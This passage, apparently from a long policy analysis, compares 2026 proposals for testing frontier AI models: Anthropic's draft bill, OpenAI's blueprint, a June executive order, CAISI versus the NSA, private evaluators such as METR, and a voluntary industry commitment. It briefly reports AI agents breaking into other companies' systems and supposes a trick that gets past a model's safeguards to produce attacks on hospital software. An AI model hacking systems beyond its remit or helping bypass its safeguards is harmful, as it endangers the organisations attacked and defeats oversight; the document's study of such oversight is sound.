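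Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejected the comparison with workplace safety. He argued that officials can weigh harms against benefits when dealing with ordinary industrial dangers, but a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He added that workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He wanted AI handled in the same order, with the model taken down before the dispute is argued.

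The harm that could follow from a wrong decision mostly supports Mowshowitz's view. A wrongful ban that loses a developer three weeks of sales does real harm, but a court can end it. If a model wrongly stays available and someone uses it to attack a hospital network, no later ruling can reverse the damage. The best argument against his view is the June restriction, a temporary ban that was based on weak evidence and interrupted many customers' work. Mowshowitz himself called it "terrible" and said it had damaged relations with allies. He preferred a formal power that developers could quickly challenge in court.

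This is very close to an option Anthropic had already published in its framework, the temporary order that lapses unless a court upholds it. The company could therefore answer the main criticism of the draft by returning to that option.

### Whether the June restriction shaped the draft

Hashim thought the draft showed a company trying to protect itself after the administration had treated it erratically. He quoted Mowshowitz, who judged that Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone.

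Anthropic published its proposals for court enforcement, equal treatment and limited discretion two days before the Commerce Department imposed the restriction, so the restriction cannot have caused them. It may have made the company more attached to them, though. By October the draft included a demanding standard of proof and a clause preventing any other agency or official from suspending a model, as one might expect from a company that had just lost access to its own market.

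Yet the draft would not have protected Anthropic from another shutdown like the one in June. Cimino wrote that it would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. The Commerce Department administers the main export controls on commercial technology, so even the ban on action by other agencies would not have prevented the June restriction. A draft meant mainly to prevent another such shutdown would surely have dealt with export controls.

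Cimino gave a political explanation, writing that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI law that does not also constrain regulation. Those reservations could explain the override of state laws and the high standard of proof without any grievance over Fable. When he defended the blocking clause, he spoke of abuse in general and did not mention the June restriction. The restriction probably strengthened Anthropic's existing wish for limits, but the company has not confirmed this.

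### Revisions since October

According to Hashim, Cimino called the wording of the part on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The new version would clarify that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its own model. He promised only further discussion of the blocking power.

Amodei then widened the subject. On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law with five elements:

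- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators who work inside the company
- speed limits to keep AI from fully automating its own improvement
- control over the pace of frontier development

Some of these would restrict a developer long before it had a product to release. He called the outline "early", and it does not replace the October text.

On December 7 Amodei said that he had not read the draft, that his team had gone beyond its task by turning concepts into a complete document, and that the language on state laws was too broad. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he nevertheless said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and planned to lobby in person. His account is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's endorsement in October. It also leaves lawmakers unsure which standard the company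 now supports for blocking a model, because Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised draft.

### A serious finding ten days before launch

A hypothetical case shows how the plans differ. A developer intends to release a model on the 20th of the month. On the 10th, an evaluator finds a simple trick that gets past the safeguards and lets the model write working attacks on software that hospitals use. The evaluator estimates that one attack would cost about $600 million, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding $1 billion. The developer thinks the estimate is exaggerated and wants to keep its release date.

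Under the June 2 executive order, a government tester would do the evaluation, and only if the developer had volunteered for the scheme. The order itself would not prevent a launch on the 20th. Officials could ask for a delay, as they did with GPT-5.6, and the company would know they might use export controls if it refused.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would make the finding and recommend a fix. The developer could still launch on the 20th, but would have to publish the finding and explain its response. Few companies would want to tell hospitals that they had released the model anyway, so the publicity might well lead the developer to delay the launch. Publicity would have less effect on a developer desperate to catch up with a competitor.

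Anthropic's June framework would put a private evaluator in this position. The evaluator could publish its concern immediately if it kept the developer's confidential information secret, but it would have no explicit duty to warn the agency before launch. If the agency did learn of the problem, it could argue that a one-in-five chance of a billion-dollar attack was a "significant" risk. The developer would probably reply that the violation concerns models "as deployed" and that this one was not yet on sale. If Congress had chosen to allow temporary orders, the agency might stop the launch or reverse it within days. If Congress had chosen fines alone, the model would launch on the 20th and the developer might pay a fine later.

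The October draft would inform the government sooner. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, so officials would know by the 13th. They would then have seven days to assemble their own evidence and win an order from a judge who owed them no deference. Commerce would probably lose or run out of time. The developer could point out that the evaluator's best estimate was well below $1 billion. It could also argue that the danger was not imminent, since a criminal would still have to obtain the model, choose a target and carry out the attack. The evaluator might decide for the same reason that it had nothing to report.

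| | Must the evaluator warn the government before launch? | Could the government stop the launch on the 20th? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The tester is the government, if the developer takes part | No, except by persuasion or under other laws |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The tester is CAISI | No, but the developer must publish the finding |
| Anthropic's framework | No explicit duty | Perhaps, if Congress allows temporary orders |
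| October draft | Yes, within 72 hours if the risk is imminent | Only with a court order by then, which is unlikely here |

If the evaluator gave a larger estimate of the likely damage, such as $2 billion, Commerce would meet the financial threshold but still have to prove within the same seven days that the harm was imminent.

Combining Anthropic's two proposals, the 72-hour warning from October and the temporary order from June, would help more. Commerce could learn of the trick by the 13th, halt the launch for perhaps three weeks and argue its case in that time. The developer could use the same weeks to fix the safeguard, which might end the dispute before the judge had to rule. If the model were open-weight, the order would have to come before the 20th, because a court could not recall downloaded copies.

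## Whether the institute, a security agency or private evaluators should do the testing

Trump's June order has the National Security Agency decide which models need a closer look. OpenAI's blueprint called for CAISI, a civilian office, to run the evaluations, and Anthropic's framework would begin with private evaluators.

| | US institute | NSA | Private evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Tests AI models full time, and borrows weapons specialists | Strong on cyberattacks, but biology is other agencies' work | Varies by firm |
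| Access to secrets | Classified help from other agencies | Its own classified intelligence | Whatever the developer shows them, and normally nothing classified |
| Speed | Limited by a small staff | Up to 30 days under the order | Can work inside a company all year, but there are few of them |
| Independence | From developers, but not from the president | The same | From the government, but they need the developer's consent unless a law requires access |
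| Who pays | Congress | Congress | Developers, donors or a shared fund |

### The agencies in charge under the June order

According to the text in the Federal Register, the Treasury Secretary, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop the secret benchmark and design the voluntary framework. The NSA's director makes the final decision on which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and defence officials. The three agencies had to consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST, about the system as a whole, but the order does not list the Commerce Department among those consulted on the final decision. The order does not mention CAISI.

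*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called putting an intelligence agency in the lead on commercial AI "a significant institutional choice". The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The order gives developers no rights they can enforce in court, so a company that disagreed with the director could do little except stay out of the scheme.

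There is a good case for the NSA testing whether models can help with cyberattacks. It breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones, so its staff know which attacks are realistic. They also already have the clearances and secure computers that a civilian office would have to borrow. CAISI's predecessor needed the NSA's help with the cyber tasks when it tested o1 in 2024.

The case is much weaker for other risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control, which are outside the NSA's field. An agency that uses software flaws for spying may also want to keep a powerful hacking model for itself, or keep the flaws it finds secret. Google hopes that other countries will accept one American test, but for that they would have to trust the tester. Few governments would take a spy agency's word about a product their citizens use, especially if the evidence were classified.

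Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, argued for using both CAISI and the NSA. On June 26, after reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing, Budd (2026) wrote to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He praised the NSA's "world-class" expertise but asked that CAISI be allowed to keep working alongside the agency and to publish the results where possible. He argued that outside researchers and companies build on published findings, and that CAISI had warned businesses about unsafe models in its reports on DeepSeek.

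### Why OpenAI preferred CAISI

OpenAI's Chris Lehane told Politico that the company was pleased with the order but would try in private conversations to persuade Trump to give the evaluations to CAISI, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). He said that CAISI had the "sophisticated testing" needed, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had already shared information with it and built a close relationship.

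He also worried that the benchmark would leave companies unsure how much scrutiny to expect from the NSA, asking, "When do you hit the capability threshold?" OpenAI's blueprint did not contain a threshold either, so his question, though fair, isn't really an argument for CAISI.

The blueprint has a better argument. OpenAI wanted an institution that could give policymakers "independent technical advice" on a range of risks, and the NSA's role under the order covers only one of them. OpenAI still asked the government to direct the security agencies to support the evaluations and immediately make staff and data available to CAISI, so that CAISI would have the NSA's knowledge without the NSA being in charge.

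OpenAI also had an interest in this outcome. It had worked with CAISI since 2024 and helped it develop its methods, and it wanted CAISI to have no power to stop a launch. A developer is more comfortable with a familiar civilian tester in an advisory role than with an intelligence agency that has a secret standard. But this arrangement would also be better for the public, provided CAISI published its findings.

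Anthropic did not name an agency in June, but its October draft gave enforcement to the Commerce Department. Google wanted a new standards body funded largely by industry. Meta, Microsoft and xAI do not appear to have said publicly whether they prefer CAISI or the NSA.

CAISI has had a larger part in practice than the order suggests. Reuters reported in October that it plays a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. Its influence on decisions is less clear. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, reported that CAISI seemed to have tested Anthropic's restricted model days before the company took it offline, and that CAISI's head, Chris Fall, had been briefed on what the model could do. The evaluations appeared to have had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members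 and business leaders.

If that account is right, the choice of tester mattered less in June than whether officials had to consider the test. The NSA might have been harder to ignore because the order gives its director a formal decision to make. As a remedy, OpenAI proposed having CAISI's director report directly to the Commerce Secretary or another cabinet-level official. Congress is considering the bigger step of moving CAISI out of NIST. The House bill on CAISI calls for a study of the move, and Transformer's sources said some lawmakers had discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, partly because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth.

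### Private evaluators in the two companies' plans

Anthropic's framework would require developers to regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, starting within six months of enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and system cards, use the developer's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review of the risk report, covering the quality of the reasoning, whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the developer about the level of risk. The evaluator would have to protect trade secrets and national security information but could otherwise publish what it liked, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review.

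Anthropic's evaluator would have a wider job than pre-release testing. CAISI usually examines a model, whereas this evaluator would also judge the developer's argument that the model is safe enough to sell.

Anthropic wrote that a government agency would "ideally" be able to do all of this, and that a public evaluation function could eventually "supplement or even substitute for" private evaluators. It therefore seems to have chosen private evaluators because it thought the government was not ready, not because it objected to public testing. It did not say when the change should happen or how much capacity the agency would need first.

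OpenAI proposed two kinds of private review in addition to CAISI's own tests. In an annual audit, a third party would check whether a large developer had followed the safety rules, including its own safety framework and internal controls. In a periodic technical assessment, an organisation certified by CAISI would examine progress toward AI that improves AI, powerful models used only inside the company, and the security of model weights. Neither review can replace the other, because a company could obey every rule and still have a dangerous model.

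Few organisations can do this work today. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that OpenAI's plan assumes a private industry built from scratch, and suggested that with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. This argument is strong, because CAISI would have to write standards for private assessors, certify them and give some of them grants before they could start work. For five companies, it might take less effort for CAISI to do the assessments itself. Private firms become more useful if the number of developers grows, or if the government's tester is slow, politically compromised or short of staff.

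OpenAI said safety needs several sources of expertise, not "a single institutional gatekeeper". It wanted companies to stay free to share models with outside researchers before or during CAISI's review. This is sensible, because two testers with different methods are more likely to find a flaw than one, though each additional copy of an unprotected model adds a security risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information.

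### Evaluator shopping

A developer that can choose its evaluator has a reason to pick the least demanding one. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping". Suppose one evaluator would raise a serious objection to four risk reports in ten, a second to two in ten and a third to none. Developers would tend to hire the third. The other two would lose business until they closed or became more lenient, even though no one had paid for a false report. Credit-rating agencies faced a similar temptation to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that paid for ratings could take their business elsewhere.

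Anthropic suggested several remedies in June, and they work on different parts of the problem:

- A licence could keep out the third evaluator, if the licensing body could tell that it was careless and not simply lucky in its clients.
- Government ratings, based on criteria such as the rigour of an evaluator's public reasoning, would make a lenient choice embarrassing.
- Random assignment would take the choice away from developers. In the example, each evaluator would get a third of the work, and the average risk report would have a one-in-five chance of a serious objection instead of none.
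- A pooled fund, paid for by the industry or the government, would keep an evaluator's income from depending on any one developer.

Random assignment is the most effective of these measures at preventing developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, but Anthropic suggested it only for highly rated evaluators and "particularly in high-stakes cases". It also requires enough evaluators to choose from. A pooled fund would still let a developer pick a lenient firm unless someone else made the appointments. Anthropic also wanted evaluators to certify their independence by disclosing their funding, shareholdings, board seats and employment. It suggested waiting periods before an evaluator's staff could take a job with a developer.

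The October draft seems to have kept much less of this. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That rule would prevent a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but the developer could still look for a more favorable evaluator the next year.

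Hashim reported that, unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft had no standards or licences and let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". An Anthropic spokesperson had said that the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework. That is only partly true for evaluators, because the framework called for published standards and for exploring licences. The draft also left out ratings and random assignment, but the framework had presented these only as options for the government, so omitting them did not break a firm promise.

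OpenAI's blueprint addresses the problem with CAISI certification of technical assessors and common audit standards. It includes no random assignment or pooled fund, and it says developers should "retain" their own auditors, which presumably means paying them. It would therefore stop a company from hiring an unqualified assessor, but not from choosing the most lenient qualified one.

### METR's work inside Anthropic

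Anthropic has already tried a version of its own plan. In September 2026, Amodei promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had begun receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

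In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it was not, because METR was too small and Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges thought that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to step aside.

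The bank comparison is misleading because a bank supervisor works for a public authority and the bank cannot dismiss the supervisor. But social ties are hard to avoid in such a small field, and they would affect a public tester too. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment work at OpenAI. In April, the White House removed CAISI's director after four days, partly, according to Transformer, out of hostility to Anthropic, the director's former employer.

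The first result of the arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on November 5 and examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

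That is reasonable to protect, and METR had secured the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to take METR's judgment largely on trust, and much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Anthropic's June framework had set a higher standard for developers' own risk reports, saying that the public should be able to reach a conclusion about the level of risk similar to the one they would reach if they had seen everything.

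Even so, the public learned more from this private assessment than from CAISI, which published nothing comparable on an American developer that autumn. Funding may become another difference between the two evaluators. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, about seven times CAISI's annual appropriation, although the commitments may cover several years. CAISI also had half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which brought its total for 2026 to about $15 million, according to Transformer.

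### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The White House also moved toward private evaluators. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on September 29: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, is not on the list.

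The commitment has four layers: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The external auditors are supposed to check that the controls and monitoring work and that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (text quoted by TechSpot). That wording reflects the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. The audits therefore concern how well a company controls its models, and these accounts do not mention weapons risks.

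The commitment has no reported penalties, and companies can apparently pick their auditors and keep the findings private. These conditions make evaluator shopping easiest, and none of the remedies Anthropic had suggested are in place. A company that signed could satisfy the audit promise with a cheap, friendly review that no outsider ever read. Anthropic linked its work with METR to the commitment and went further than it required by letting METR publish.

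In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment as a path toward self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. One is what happens to the government's own tester, CAISSI. As reported, none of the four layers gives it a role. It does not choose the auditors, set their standards or receive their reports. The companies' separate testing agreements with CAISSI remain, but according to ABC News, the administration has not said how it will monitor whether anyone keeps the new promises. Giving CAISSI the audit reports would have been an obvious way to do so.

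### The White House's control of CAISSI

Two weeks after the signing, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Reuters, which relayed the story, wrote that they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Budd had asked to let CAISI publish. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leadership closer to where AI decisions were made. A senior Commerce official gave a friendlier account, saying that Secretary Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center.

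The informal reporting that former officials described to the Associated Press in November is probably part of the same change. The White House did not explain it in a statement to the AP, and instead mentioned Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks he had commissioned from his science advisers.

The official explanation is plausible. If Transformer was right that CAISI's tests of Anthropic's model had little effect on the June restriction, direct access to the president's advisers could help CAISI's warnings reach decision-makers. The British institute shows that closeness to the head of government need not compromise a tester's work. Transformer noted in July that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also served as the prime minister's AI adviser, yet the institute kept publishing results that embarrassed a developer.

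CAISSI's situation is worse because its results on American models are secret. Advisers could soften a finding about a company's model to keep good relations with the company, or exaggerate one because they dislike it, and outsiders could not tell. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this. In September, Cairncross's office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them, so for a few weeks it was restricting the only other government body whose reports might have exposed a distorted American one.

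One of the main advantages of a public tester was that it did not answer to anyone with a stake in the result, but CAISI answers to a White House that has tied its reputation to American AI. This weakens the case for relying on CAISI alone more than it weakens the case for a government tester, because a private evaluator still cannot check a model's answers against classified weapons research and still needs the developer's permission for access unless a law grants it. Moving the work to the NSA would not help, because the NSA also answers to the president and publishes even less.

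A legal duty to publish at least a summary of each evaluation would do more than another change of department. OpenAI's proposal that developers disclose CAISI's findings would also help, because officials could not withhold a result that the company had to publish. The House bill would protect CAISI from abolition, but it lets the director, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, decide what to publish.

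No developer appears to have commented publicly on the new reporting line. The closest statement is in OpenAI's blueprint, written four months before the move. In it, OpenAI asked the White House to help build up CAISI by coordinating staff, resources and expertise, but wanted CAISI's director to report to a cabinet-level official. OpenAI did not say what should happen if the president's advisers started to manage CAISI.
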